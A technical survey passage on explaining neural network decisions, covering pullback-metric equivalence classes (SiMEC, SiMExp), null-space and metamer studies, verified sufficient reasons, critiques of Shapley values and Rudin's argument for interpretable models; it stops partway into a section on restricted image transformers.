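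For the small model x1·x2 at (2, 1), the set is the branch of the curve x2 = 2/x1 that passes through that point. The curve shows that doubling x1 and halving x2 leaves the output unchanged, which the scores (1, 1) don't show. The set depends only on the function, so it is the same for the program that multiplies and the one that adds logarithms. Nobody can write down such a formula for a transformer, so the hard part is finding members of the set.

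### A distance that counts only changes in the output

Benfenati and colleagues begin by replacing the ordinary distance between inputs with one that counts only changes in the output. A small step v changes the output by about J·v, where J is the Jacobian. The squared size of that change is

|J·v|² = vᵀ(JᵀJ)v

The matrix JᵀJ is the pullback metric. Its name comes from the fact that it carries the notion of distance from the output space back to the input space. For the small model at (2, 1), J is the row (1, 2), which gives

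JᵀJ = [[1, 2], [2, 4]]

By this measure, raising x1 by 0.1 is a step of length 0.1, and raising x2 by 0.1 is a step of length 0.2. The step (0.2, −0.1) changes both inputs but has length 0 because the two effects cancel.

The eigenvectors of the matrix give all such directions. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 2) gives (5, 10), so that direction has eigenvalue 5. Multiplying it by (2, −1) gives (0, 0), so that direction has eigenvalue 0 and is a null direction, meaning that the output doesn't change along it to first order. Scaled to length 1, this null direction is (2, −1)/√5.

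The output is constant along the null direction only to first order. A step of length t in that direction gives exactly 2 − 0.4t², so a step of 0.1 leaves the output nearly unchanged at 1.996, but a step of 1 lowers it to 1.6. A step of only 0.1 in the direction of (1, 2) raises the output to 2.23.

### From null directions to equivalence classes

To keep the output fixed over a longer distance, we have to take small steps and recompute the null direction after each one, because the direction changes from point to point. For example, it is (2, −1)/√5 at (2, 1) and (1, −2)/√5 at (1, 2). Ten steps of 0.1 from (2, 1), all towards larger x1, end with an output of about 1.97, compared with 1.6 for a single step of 1. As the steps shrink, the path approaches the curve x2 = 2/x1.

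The length of a path is the sum of the pullback lengths of its tiny steps, and it equals the distance the output travels along the path. The path from (2, 1) to (4, 0.5) along the curve has length zero, although the ordinary distance between the points is more than 2. The equivalence class of an input is the set of all points connected to it by a path of length zero. Benfenati and Marta (2022) developed the theory behind this construction in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I*. The word "singular" refers to a metric that can assign zero length to a nonzero step. Benfenati and Marta (2021) point out in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* that a pullback metric must do this whenever a network has more inputs than outputs.

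Requiring a connecting path excludes some inputs with the same output. The point (−2, −1) also gives 2, but any path there from (2, 1) has to cross a place where x1 or x2 is 0. The output must fall from 2 to 0 and rise again, so every such path has a length of at least 4, and the two points lie in different classes. Someone trying to understand the model by exploring the class of (2, 1) would therefore not discover that changing both signs leaves the output the same, which is an important fact about multiplication.

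### Where the smoothness assumptions fail

The theory assumes that every layer is smooth and that the Jacobian always has the highest possible rank, meaning the largest number of independent directions that affect the output. The small model breaks the rank assumption at (0, 0). Both derivatives are 0 there, so the pullback metric contains only zeros and every direction looks null. But a step of 1 along the diagonal raises the output to 0.5. The points with output 0 form a cross made of the two axes, which is not a smooth curve at its centre. *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (Benfenati and Marta, 2024) removes such points and applies the theorems to the rest of the space.

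The same paper extends the theory to networks with ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose a model takes three inputs and returns ReLU(3·x1). Where x1 is positive, each equivalence class is a flat plane, because x1 must stay fixed while the other two inputs can vary. Where x1 is negative, the output is always 0, so the whole half-space is one class. Numerical error can move a computed path from a plane into the half-space. To prevent this, Benfenati and Marta count the null directions after each step and stop if the number changes. For some other operations, they must instead check for jumps in the metric's entries. They recommend skipping that check when the input has many dimensions, because it is slow and numerical error may hide the boundaries anyway. They accept that a path may then pass through several neighbouring classes whose outputs are very close but not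 equal.

Transformers usually use smooth variants of ReLU, so Benfenati and colleagues apply the theory to them directly. But smoothness doesn't guarantee constant rank, as the small model shows.

A practical version of the problem also arises whenever a classifier is confident. With two labels, the probability p changes with the difference between their scores at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0002 when p is 0.9998. The pullback metric squares these rates, so at a confident prediction even its nonzero eigenvalues can be tiny. A program then has to classify each eigenvalue as zero or nonzero, and Benfenati and colleagues mention that rounding can even make some negative. Using the scores as the output would avoid this particular problem but would also change which inputs count as equivalent.

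### Nine directions among thousands

The ten probabilities from a classifier with ten labels always add up to 1, so the ten rows of the Jacobian add up to zero. At most nine of the rows are therefore independent, and the pullback metric has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, or two if the classifier has three labels. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so with ten labels at least 3,063 perpendicular directions around it are null.

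For 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, Benfenati and Marta count 784 − 10 = 774 null dimensions. Since the network's ten output probabilities add up to 1, the number is at least 775.

The nine directions can be different for every image, just as the small model's null direction changed between (2, 1) and (1, 2), so the model can react to more than nine things overall. Almost any edit includes some movement in the directions that matter, so most edits are not harmless. The counting argument can fail when the outputs outnumber the inputs that are free to change. BERT's original task, filling in a missing word, has about 30,000 possible outputs. If only one word piece may change, the input has 768 free numbers, and there may be no exact null direction.

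These classes have too many members to list. Benfenati and Marta therefore explore them with a random walk, which follows one randomly chosen null direction at a time. They also consider building a grid by stepping along every null direction from every point already found, but for the digit images, ten rounds of this would produce at least 10²³⁰⁰ points.

### SiMEC and SiMExp

Benfenati and colleagues use two algorithms that differ in a single step. SiMEC (Singular Metric Equivalence Class) tries to stay in the class of the original input, and SiMExp (Singular Metric Exploration) tries to leave it. Both work as follows:

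1. Convert the image or text into embeddings, and choose which patches or word pieces may change.
2. Compute the Jacobian of the output probabilities and, from it, the pullback metric.
3. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues.
4. For SiMEC, pick a random eigenvector whose eigenvalue is zero. For SiMExp, pick one whose eigenvalue is not zero.
5. Move the embeddings by a step of length δ in that direction, and return to step 2.
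6. Move any embedding that has left the feasible region back to it.
7. Decode the embeddings into pixels or words.

The step length is

δ = η · √(smallest nonzero eigenvalue / largest eigenvalue)

with η as an adjustable multiplier. A metric that is very sensitive in one direction and barely sensitive in another therefore gets short steps. But the rule takes no account of how sharply the class curves. The small model has only one nonzero eigenvalue at (2, 1), so the ratio is 1, and with η = 1 the step length is also 1. SiMEC would then change the output from 2 to 1.6 in its first step. The 2024 version of the paper used 1 divided by the square root of the largest eigenvalue, which gives a step of 0.45 and an output of 1.92. (It also turned the eigenvalues into importance scores for patches and words.) Classifiers with several nonzero eigenvalues of very different sizes will get much shorter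 steps from the newer rule, so the small model is a harsh test. Still, users have to check the output along the way, and can't rely on the name of the algorithm.

The feasible region is a box. Benfenati and colleagues use the embedding layer's weights to compute each coordinate's lowest and highest possible values over all legal inputs, with the position vector included. They acknowledge that this box is larger than the set of embeddings that real inputs produce. An embedding inside it may not correspond to any image or text.

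Decoding differs between images and text. For images, the transformers are built with an invertible embedding layer, and running it backward recovers the pixels. For text, a BERT model trained to fill in missing words predicts a word from each changed embedding. The decoded patches or words then go back into the original input. The text decoder adds errors, so an embedding that keeps the original probabilities may decode to a sentence that changes them.

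SiMExp can find counterfactuals, which are changed inputs that receive a different label. But it chooses at random among the directions that affect the output, so it doesn't search for the closest counterfactual or target a particular label. Finding the smallest change that would get a loan approved, for example, requires a different search method.

### Experiments on four datasets

Benfenati and colleagues tested both algorithms on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photos of ten kinds of animals and vehicles), using a transformer trained for each. For text, they used existing BERT models on WinoBias, a set of sentences for studying gender bias, and Measuring-Hate-Speech, whose labels are neutral, offensive and hate speech. In the main experiments, the algorithms could change every patch of an image but only the word piece with the highest saliency score in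 each sentence. Each run lasted 1,000 steps.

To see how far the outputs drifted, they counted how often two labels swapped places in the model's ranking. The averages per 1,000 steps were:

| Dataset | SiMEC, η = 1 | SiMEC, η = 10 | SiMExp, η = 1 | SiMExp, η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.31 | 11.91 |
| CIFAR10 | 0 | 0.12 | 2.60 | 18.70 |
| WinoBias | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 3.25 |
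| Measuring-Hate-Speech | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 3.64 |

The two algorithms clearly behave differently, even with steps ten times the default length. At that length, SiMExp changed the predicted label in at least some runs on all four datasets. But the count includes swaps between labels to which the model assigns very low probability, so the figure of 18.70 doesn't measure how often the prediction changed. That figure also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 15.90.

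The probabilities show the same pattern. On the hate-speech data, the original label kept an average probability of 0.88 under SiMEC, but its average fell to 0.44 under SiMExp.

Benfenati and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that moves the embeddings up or down the gradient and adds a little random noise perpendicular to it. With the same number of steps and the same average step length, the simpler method was worse both at staying in the class and at leaving it. But it is a weak baseline for SiMEC, because moving along the gradient changes the output by design, while SiMEC is meant to keep the output constant. Using only noise perpendicular to the gradients of all the labels would have been a harder test, but that is close to SiMEC itself.

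In the published CIFAR10 example, which starts from a photo of a cat, both algorithms' decoded images still look like the cat after 750 steps, but the transformer labels SiMExp's version "dog". In an earlier experiment by Benfenati and Marta on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, SiMExp turned an image of a 4 into one that looks like a 9, while the probability of "4" fell from 99.7% to 29.7% and that of "9" rose to 70.5%. So an input that leaves its equivalence class may or may not change in a way that a person would recognise.

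### What survives decoding

An explanation for people has to use the decoded images and sentences, so Benfenati and colleagues next compared the model's probabilities for each embedding with those for its decoded version. They measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability would have to move to turn one set of probabilities into the other. The median gap was 0.0 for SiMEC and 0.049 for SiMExp. In 10.9% of the cases where SiMExp's decoded input got a different label from its embedding, the labels came to agree later in the run, after about 290 steps on average.

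SiMEC's median of 0.0 is weaker evidence than it sounds because its decoded outputs hardly change. From one step to the next, the average difference in pixels or word pieces was 0.002, compared with 0.083 for SiMExp. In the published example from the hate-speech data, SiMEC's sentence after 760 steps was identical to the original. An unchanged sentence necessarily gets its original probabilities, so a reader can't learn from it what the model ignores. In the same sentence, SiMExp replaced one word piece with a full stop and another with "die", and the label changed from "offensive" to "hate speech".

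Part of the reason is that the walk is random. If each of 1,000 steps goes in a new perpendicular direction, the walk ends only √1000, or about 32, step lengths from its start. SiMExp has far fewer directions to choose from, and Benfenati and colleagues estimate that it covered a region about ten times as large. Text is harder still because a word's embedding can move some distance before the decoder switches to another word.

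The experiments show that SiMEC can change a transformer's embeddings while keeping its output nearly constant, but not that people can learn from the results what the model ignores. Benfenati and colleagues leave the use of their method for local explanation to future work.

The idea works best when each input number has a clear meaning. Benfenati and Marta trained a network to predict a power plant's output from temperature, exhaust vacuum, air pressure and humidity. Starting from one hour's readings, SiMEC traced other combinations of the four for which the network still predicted 469.69 megawatts. An engineer can read these combinations without a decoder and judge whether the trade-offs are physically sensible.

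The method also takes a lot of computing time. On an H100, a graphics processor for data centres, each step took 0.050 seconds per patch for MNIST, 0.126 per patch for CIFAR10, and about 0.3 per word piece for the two text datasets. At that rate, 1,000 steps with a single word piece take about five minutes. Finding all the eigenvectors is the slowest part, and the time it takes grows with the cube of the number of coordinates, so twice as many coordinates take eight times as long. Benfenati and colleagues suggest computing only some of the eigenvectors in larger models. This should help a great deal when there are few labels, because a direction is null if it is perpendicular to each row of the Jacobian, and ten labels give only ten rows.

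### Very different images in the same class

A random walk is a poor way to see how varied an equivalence class can be. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, deliberately searched for matching images. They studied the vision transformer in ImageBind, which turns images, text and other data into vectors of 1,024 numbers. Other programs use an image's vector to classify it. The Jacobian of the vector with respect to the pixels has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns, so at least 149,504 directions around any image are null.

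They first checked that the null directions have little effect. The vector changed about 100 times as fast along random directions as along null ones, which is consistent with a random direction being a mix of null directions and ones that matter. It changed about 100 times as fast along the directions their search followed as along random ones.

The search takes a starting image and a target image, and adjusts the starting image's pixels step by step until its vector matches the target's. With changes too small to notice, it could give a photo of a cat nearly the same vector as a racing car, a panda or a zebra, and ImageBind then classified the photo as the target. The method also worked on several other vision transformers. Any classifier that uses only the vector must treat the altered cat and the real racing car almost identically, however well it is trained.

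So a transformer can treat alike two inputs that no person would group together. Salman and colleagues matched the vectors only approximately, and a match by itself doesn't prove that a path of length zero joins the two images, though they do give an example of a path connecting such regions. Either way, a user who runs SiMEC on the racing car and sees 1,000 slightly different racing cars could wrongly conclude that the model recognises cars by the features people use. Level Set Traversal, an algorithm that Benfenati and Marta describe, also searches towards a target, building a path between two different images that receive the same label.

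### Naming what a classifier discards

Even a varied set of equivalent inputs leaves the reader to work out what they have in common. Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Make it SING*, try to describe it in words. They look only at a classifier's last layer, which multiplies a vector of features f by a matrix W to get the scores. If W·v = 0, then

W(f + v) = W·f + W·v = W·f

and adding v changes no score. The set of all such v is the null space of W. In a network with 2,048 features and 1,000 labels, it has at least 1,048 dimensions. Because the last layer is linear, this holds for steps of any length and the null space is the same for every image. SiMEC, by contrast, has to find new null directions after every step. The price of this convenience is that the method can't detect anything that earlier layers have already discarded.

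The SING method splits an image's features into a part that affects the scores and a part in the null space, then removes the second part. It translates the features before and after removal into the vector space of CLIP, a model trained to place images near matching descriptions. The angle between the two translated vectors, called the Image Score, measures how much content the null space held. The Attribute Score measures how much closer the removal moved the image to a given phrase, such as "an image of a jellyfish". An ideal classifier has a high Image Score, because it can ignore backgrounds and colours, and an Attribute Score near zero for the correct label. The project's demonstration page, *SING* (2026), counts an Image Score above 12 degrees or an Attribute Score beyond 4 degrees in either direction as substantial.

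Yadid and colleagues compared five classifiers, using 10,000 feature vectors for each. DinoViT, a vision transformer, came closest to the ideal, with Attribute Scores typically below 1 degree. ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, had larger scores that varied by label, most notably for "porcupine" and "sports car". For these two labels, the null space contained information about the object itself that the last layer didn't use.

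They also deliberately moved features within the null space, pushing those of sports cars towards "an image of a jellyfish" until the Image Score reached 40 degrees. The Attribute Score changed by 12.0 degrees for ResNet50 and 5.0 for DinoViT, although no classifier's scores changed. In a separate check, steps in the null space barely changed the classifiers' scores, while random steps of the same size changed them noticeably.

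The mathematics guarantees that the scores stay the same, but not that the descriptions in words are accurate, because those depend on the translation into CLIP. In a validation test, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the true CLIP vectors, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees and is larger than most of the differences the method interprets. The error may partly cancel when comparing two translated vectors, and the ranking of the models stayed the same when Yadid and colleagues replaced CLIP with another model. Removing part of a feature vector may also leave one that no actual image would produce. The jellyfish-like pictures in the paper come from an image generator, and Yadid and colleagues use them only as illustrations.

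### Metamers and human perception

Vision scientists use the term metamers for stimuli that differ physically but look the same to an observer. A model metamer is an artificial input optimised to produce the same activations as a natural input in a chosen layer of a network. In 2023, as *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports, Jenelle Feather and colleagues used model metamers to test whether networks and people ignore the same differences between inputs. They generated metamers from successive layers of more than a dozen image networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories.

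People could recognise some of the metamers from early layers. Those from late layers looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing, even though the networks' activations matched those for the original photo. The same happened when people listened to metamers from two speech networks. The networks had learned to ignore differences that matter a great deal to people. Training on deliberately misleading inputs made the metamers more recognisable than any other remedy the researchers tried, but didn't make them fully recognisable.

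Much of what a network treats alike is specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes metamers that match several networks at once, produced by switching between the networks every few optimisation steps. With suitable settings, these metamers looked natural and recognisable even when generated from late layers, unlike those from a single network.

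Among equivalent inputs used as explanations, natural-looking examples are easier to understand, but choosing only those leaves out the model's peculiarities. The noise-like images are less plausible but more faithful evidence about that particular model. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) shows that the search method also matters. Its gradient-free search found images that were much further from the original photo than metamers were. Yet for the late layers of ordinary networks, other networks recognised these images far more often than they recognised the metamers.

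## Explanation as a condition guaranteed to fix the output

Researchers with a background in logic, including Joao Marques-Silva, define the explanation of a decision as a set of input features that guarantees the label. As long as those features keep their values, no allowed change to the others can alter the label. These researchers want a proof because a search for equivalent inputs only produces examples, and however many it finds, the next input tested may get a different label. For a comment labelled offensive, the explanation might be two words that fix the label whatever the other words are. The probabilities may vary as long as the label stays the same, unlike in an equivalence class.

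### Sufficient reasons

The literature calls such a set a sufficient reason or an abductive explanation. The definition in *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) depends on a domain Ω, which contains all the inputs that count as possible. A set S of features is sufficient for the label of x if

for every x′ in Ω: if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then label(x′) = label(x)

The whole input is always sufficient, so a useful reason also has to be short. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any one feature would break the guarantee, and minimum if no other sufficient set has fewer features. A minimal set need not be minimum. For example, if x1 is sufficient alone, and x2 and x3 are sufficient only together, then {x2, x3} is minimal but not minimum.

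Suppose the small model labels an input "positive" if x1·x2 > 1, so that (2, 1) is positive, and suppose x1 can take any value in [0, 3] and x2 any value in [0.6, 3]. Fixing x1 = 2 guarantees the positive label because the product is then at least 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, but fixing x2 = 1 doesn't, since x1 could be 0.5, which gives a product of 0.5. The only minimal reason is therefore x1 = 2. Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) nevertheless credits both inputs equally.

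### Anchors and counterfactuals

A sufficient reason fixes features at exact values, so it may apply to few other inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) introduced anchors, which are rules that can cover a range of values. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an anchor's coverage as the probability that an input satisfies the rule. Its precision is the probability that an input satisfying the rule gets the same label as the original input.

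If all points in the small model's domain are equally likely, the rule x1 ≥ 1 has a coverage of 0.67 and a precision of about 0.98, with exceptions such as (1.1, 0.7). The rule x1 ≥ 1.7 has no exceptions, which makes it a perfect anchor, but its coverage is only 0.43.

A weak counterfactual is any input with a different label, such as (0.5, 1), and a strong counterfactual is the closest such input. If the small model's inputs can take any value, the nearest point on the boundary is about (1.87, 0.54), which is 0.48 away from (2, 1), so every point closer than that keeps the label. A strong counterfactual therefore guarantees the label throughout a region, as a perfect anchor does. Günther and colleagues prove that perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals are both informative about the model's other predictions.

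Most programs that search for counterfactuals follow a gradient towards the desired label and can't prove that no closer counterfactual exists. They may also end at an input unlike any real case. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (Pegios, Feragen and colleagues, 2024) addresses the second problem by searching inside a generative model, with a pullback metric that penalizes leaving the region where the data lie. On census records, 150 steps of this search ended at a distance of 0.05 from real records, compared with 0.41 for ordinary gradient steps. The result is more realistic but still a weak counterfactual, because the search can't prove that nothing closer exists.

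Any counterfactual in the domain must change at least one feature of every sufficient reason, since otherwise the reason would not guarantee the output. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact to find the shortest sufficient reason. The program collects counterexamples, finds the smallest set of words that includes at least one changed word from each, and uses a verifier to check whether that set is sufficient. If it isn't, the verifier returns another counterexample and the program tries again.

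### Finding a reason with a verifier

In 2019 Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva computed such reasons by translating a network into logical constraints and giving them to a general-purpose solver. Their networks had a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons and distinguished two handwritten digits. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, instead used Marabou, a program built to verify neural networks, and allowed each feature to change by at most ε. VeriX works as follows:

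1. Start with every feature fixed.
2. Let the next feature vary by up to ε, together with all the features already freed.
3. Ask the verifier whether any such change can alter the label.
4. If the verifier proves that none can, leave the feature free. If it finds a counterexample, fix the feature permanently and save the counterexample as a counterfactual.
5. Repeat until no features are left.

No feature can be dropped from the resulting reason, but a smaller reason may exist, and the result depends on the order in which features are tested. With ε = 0.45, the small model keeps its label when only x1 varies, because x1 can't fall below 1.55. If x2 then varies too, the product can fall to 1.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.85, which changes the label, so x2 must stay fixed and the reason is x2 = 1. Testing x2 first gives x1 = 2 instead. A program therefore can't test each feature separately and then free all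 those that pass, because here both would pass and freeing both can change the label.

Wu and colleagues start with the pixels whose alteration changes the model's confidence least. The average reason for a handwritten digit was 181 pixels with this order, compared with 294 with a random order. The ranking is itself a saliency score, and Boumazouza and colleagues object that it is circular to use one to choose among possible reasons in a method meant to replace such scores. However, the guarantee doesn't depend on the ranking, and a poor ranking only makes the reason longer.

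Step 3 takes nearly all the time. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes how a typical verifier handles a network that uses ReLU. The verifier computes a lower bound on the gap between the label's score and the best rival's score over the whole region. If the bound is above 0, the label can't change. Otherwise, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign, splits the problem into the two cases and computes a tighter bound for each. With n uncertain ReLUs there may be 2ⁿ cases, so verifiers stop at a time limit. If the verifier reaches the limit without an answer for a feature, that feature stays fixed, which keeps the guarantee true but can make the reason longer than necessary.

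### Model sizes and running times

Much of the later work reduces the number of questions or the computation each one needs. VeriX+, the system presented in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), tests features in batches and splits a batch when the test fails. FAME computes linear bounds on the network's outputs and adds up the most that each pixel could shift them against the label. If the total for a group of pixels is too small to change the label, FAME frees the whole group at once. De Palma and colleagues reuse the case splits from one question as the starting point for the next.

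The table gives average results for MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels. The results use different networks and different values of ε, which is a share of the full brightness range.

| Method and network | ε | Pixels in the reason | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 5% | 181 | 175 seconds |
| VeriX+, small convolutional network | 5% | 160 | 57 seconds |
| FAME followed by VeriX+, same network | 5% | 114 | 34 seconds |
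| De Palma and colleagues, standard reason, about 230,000 ReLUs | 25% | 452 | 4 hours |
| De Palma and colleagues, revised definition, same network | 25% | 457 | 74 minutes |

FAME didn't always produce shorter reasons. On a fully connected network for traffic signs, it was about six times as fast as VeriX+, but its reasons averaged 333 features, compared with 313 for VeriX+. On a residual network for small colour photos, exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME took about 32 minutes per photo and at best freed an average of about 477 of the 1,024 pixels, so more than half of the pixels stayed in the reason.

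La Malfa and colleagues explained sentiment classifiers with up to 20,000 parameters, on texts of up to 100 words. Each word's embedding had only five numbers. One of their two algorithms took about 8 seconds on average when the embeddings could vary by 0.01, and about 42 minutes when they could vary by 0.1.

These reasons helped diagnose errors. One network labelled the review "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" negative, and the words "not" and "dreadful" in the reason suggested that it had missed the double negation. The researchers also tested for bias by looking for a reason that left out protected words, such as people's names. If no such reason exists, changing only those words can change the label. In a text that mentioned Derrida, every sufficient reason included the name. This is direct evidence that the label depended on the name, which is the kind of claim a lawyer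 or auditor might make.

Both groups also tested whether ordinary anchors guarantee the label. La Malfa and colleagues found that anchors for fully connected networks had an average precision of 0.996 on film reviews, but only 12.5% of them guaranteed the label when each remaining word could vary within a box around its 15 nearest neighbours. For convolutional networks, with boxes around 25 neighbours, no anchors guaranteed it. Some of these failures may come from points in the boxes that match no word. Wu and colleagues pasted 1,000 backgrounds behind each anchor, and only 37 of 100 anchors for digits and 15 of 100 for traffic signs kept the label every time. They contrast this with VeriX's 100%, but that figure covers only changes of at most 5% for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs, which is a much easier test than a new background.

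### Transformers

Transformers are harder to verify than ReLU networks because softmax doesn't split into linear cases and attention multiplies queries by keys. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) describes an exact result for transformers that use sparsemax, a substitute for softmax, but this result doesn't cover standard attention. According to the paper, other methods could in principle give complete answers, but nobody had yet demonstrated them on softmax attention at scale. The paper adds an exact way to handle the softmax step when the scores entering it lie in known ranges. It also reports that researchers offer other kinds of guarantee for large language models, such as statistical ones over a distribution of prompts.

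Recent proofs for transformers therefore concern parts of the network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that findings about attention heads in BERT-tiny and GPT-2 that hold for one input also hold for a region around it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) modifies the model to make proofs easier. At GPT-2 scale, it removes the normalization steps after training and replaces selected attention heads with short programs. It then verifies a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks, over a declared set of 1,280 prompts. Neither paper provides a set of input words that guarantees a label, so anyone who wants a sufficient reason for a full-sized transformer's decision still has to rely on testing.

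### The logical critique of Shapley values

Under a strict definition, a feature is irrelevant to a decision if no minimal sufficient reason contains it. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) uses this definition to test Shapley values and describes four ways they can go wrong. An irrelevant feature can get a nonzero score, or even outrank a relevant one. A relevant feature can get a score of zero, even while an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score. The exact values have these faults, so better approximations wouldn't fix them.

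The small model shows the mildest of these conflicts. If a positive label counts as 1 and a negative label as 0, and all points in the same domain are equally likely, the average label is 0.78 when neither input is known, 1 when x1 = 2 is known, and 0.67 when only x2 = 1 is known. The Shapley values are about 0.28 for x1 and −0.05 for x2, so x2 gets a nonzero score even though it is irrelevant.

The conflict can be much worse. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of features from four up, there is a Boolean function and an input for which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score in absolute value. A user who kept only the top-ranked feature would then keep one that isn't needed to guarantee the label.

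How damaging this is depends on what the user wanted to know. The score of −0.05 is correct as a statement about averages, because learning that x2 = 1 makes a positive label less likely. The theorem shows that bad cases exist, but not how often they occur in trained networks. The critique is strongest against people who use Shapley values to decide which features they can safely ignore, since the scores don't support that decision.

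### Reasons too long to read

A proof is of little use to a person who can't understand what it proves. A reason made up of 452 pixels covers more than half of a digit image, and De Palma and colleagues call it too large to be meaningful. On that network, the verifier found no counterexamples while computing standard reasons, so every pixel in them was included because the verifier ran out of time, not because it was known to matter.

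The revised definition separates these cases. When the verifier can't decide about a pixel, the program marks it "unknown" and lets it vary in later checks. This enlarges the region under test, which makes counterexamples easier to find. In the table's last row, which averages only three images, 207 of the 457 pixels had a counterexample and 249 were unknown. In one published image, the pixels with counterexamples form a small group that points to a readable change in the digit. This makes the explanation easier to use, though the full list of pixels is no shorter.

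Some of the pixels that make these reasons long are informative. Wu and colleagues found that reasons for digit classifications include many black background pixels, because white ink there could turn a 1 into an 8 or a 5. Gradient times input gives a score of 0 to any pixel whose value is 0, so it can't show that the model depends on the absence of ink there.

One can also train a network to have short reasons, as Bassan, Eliav and Gur did in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025). Their network outputs a set of features along with each prediction. During training, a second pass keeps those features and replaces the others, and the network is penalised if the prediction changes. Another penalty keeps the set small. This avoids the long search, but the first penalty only encourages sufficiency, so a verifier would still have to prove it for each new input. The method also requires training a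 model for the purpose, which doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one.

### Dependence on the domain

Changing the domain can change the reason completely, even when the model, input and label stay the same. In the domain above, x1 = 2 was sufficient and x2 = 1 was not. If each input can instead move by up to 0.6 from (2, 1), then x2 = 1 is sufficient, because the product stays at or above 1.4. But x1 = 2 is no longer sufficient, because x2 can fall to 0.4, which lowers the product to 0.8. If the inputs can move by only 0.3, the label can't change, so the reason is empty.

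Real networks behave similarly. Wu and colleagues show a handwritten 0 for which no pixel is needed when ε is 1%. At the other extreme, La Malfa and colleagues report that for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the shortest reason is the whole text when embeddings can vary by 0.1. They consider it a flaw that the original definition of abductive explanations allowed unlimited changes, because it would often return the entire input.

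One reply is to publish results for many domains. Wu and colleagues colour each pixel by the value of ε at which it becomes irrelevant, which shows how the reason grows as larger changes are allowed. Another is to choose domains that people can interpret, such as La Malfa and colleagues' boxes around neighbouring words. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, a ball of radius 0.002 around the embeddings couldn't distinguish two attention heads in BERT-tiny, but a region built from paraphrases of the input could.

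Both replies make the assumption explicit, but current verifiers can handle only fairly small domains on networks of useful size. For example, a proof might show that certain pixels fix the label "keep right" when every other pixel changes by up to 0.5%. That proof doesn't cover a photo of the same sign from a different angle.

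## The case against explaining a finished model from its inputs

Given limits like these, some critics conclude that people shouldn't explain finished networks from their inputs at all. They would rather use a model that people can read. Others would describe the network's internal computation. Some people also hope that language models can generate explanations of their own answers.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

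*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Cynthia Rudin, 2019) makes the best-known case for readable models, focusing on decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. Rudin's main argument is that an explanation that matched a model on every input would be equivalent to the model, so people could use the explanation and discard the original. Any other explanation must disagree with the model on some inputs. Rudin adds that if one explanation in ten is wrong, people can't trust the explanations, and so they can't trust the model either.

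Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple formula, found that the formula depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend on age in a way the formula couldn't represent. Since age and race are correlated in the data, an effect of age could have appeared in the formula as an effect of race. Outsiders couldn't check this by reading COMPAS because it is secret.

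Rudin also denies that courts need a black box for accuracy. On records from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check these rules by hand and contest a wrong entry in the record. Rudin claims more generally that simple and complicated models often perform about equally well on tables of meaningful features, such as age and income. That claim is harder to defend for pixels, which mean little individually.

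The argument that explanations must be wrong is strongest against explanations that stand in for the model, like ProPublica's formula. It doesn't rule out short statements that are true of the model but cover only part of its behaviour, such as the small model's sufficient reason, x1 = 2.

Rudin also objects that some explanations leave out too much. A saliency map can show which part of a photo mattered without showing what the network did with it. In one of Rudin's examples, the same photo of a dog produces nearly identical maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". A readable model avoids this problem, but even a linear one can mislead people about the world if it uses a suppressor variable. This is an input that is unrelated to the target but cancels noise in another input.

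### Image transformers that add up their patches

For images, researchers have tried to build readable models by restricting the network. ProtoPNet, an early design that Rudin helped develop, compares parts of an image with learned examples that people can look at. Most of its successors use convolutional networks. Transformers are harder to restrict because attention mixes information from different image patches in every layer.

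Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, remove that mixing. Their Hindered Transformer, or HiT, makes two changes to an ordinary image transformer:

1. Patches don't exchange information through attention. Only the classification token collects information from them, and they never receive any back.
2. The small network in each layer processes the patches but skips the classification token, so nothing scrambles what the token has collected.

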